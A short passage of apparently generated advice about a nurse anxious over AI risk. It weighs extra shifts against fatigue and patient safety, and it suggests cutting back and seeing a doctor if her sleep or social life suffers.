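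The nurse should therefore choose actions that might reduce the risk, and any relief she feels is a bonus. The 60 hours of extra shifts in her budget are five twelve-hour shifts a year. If she put all 500 of her free hours into shifts, she would work nearly one extra a week, and a tired nurse is more likely to give a patient the wrong dose. If she starts sleeping badly or losing interest in her friends, she should first drop the extra shifts and the AI news, then see a doctor if that doesn't help.
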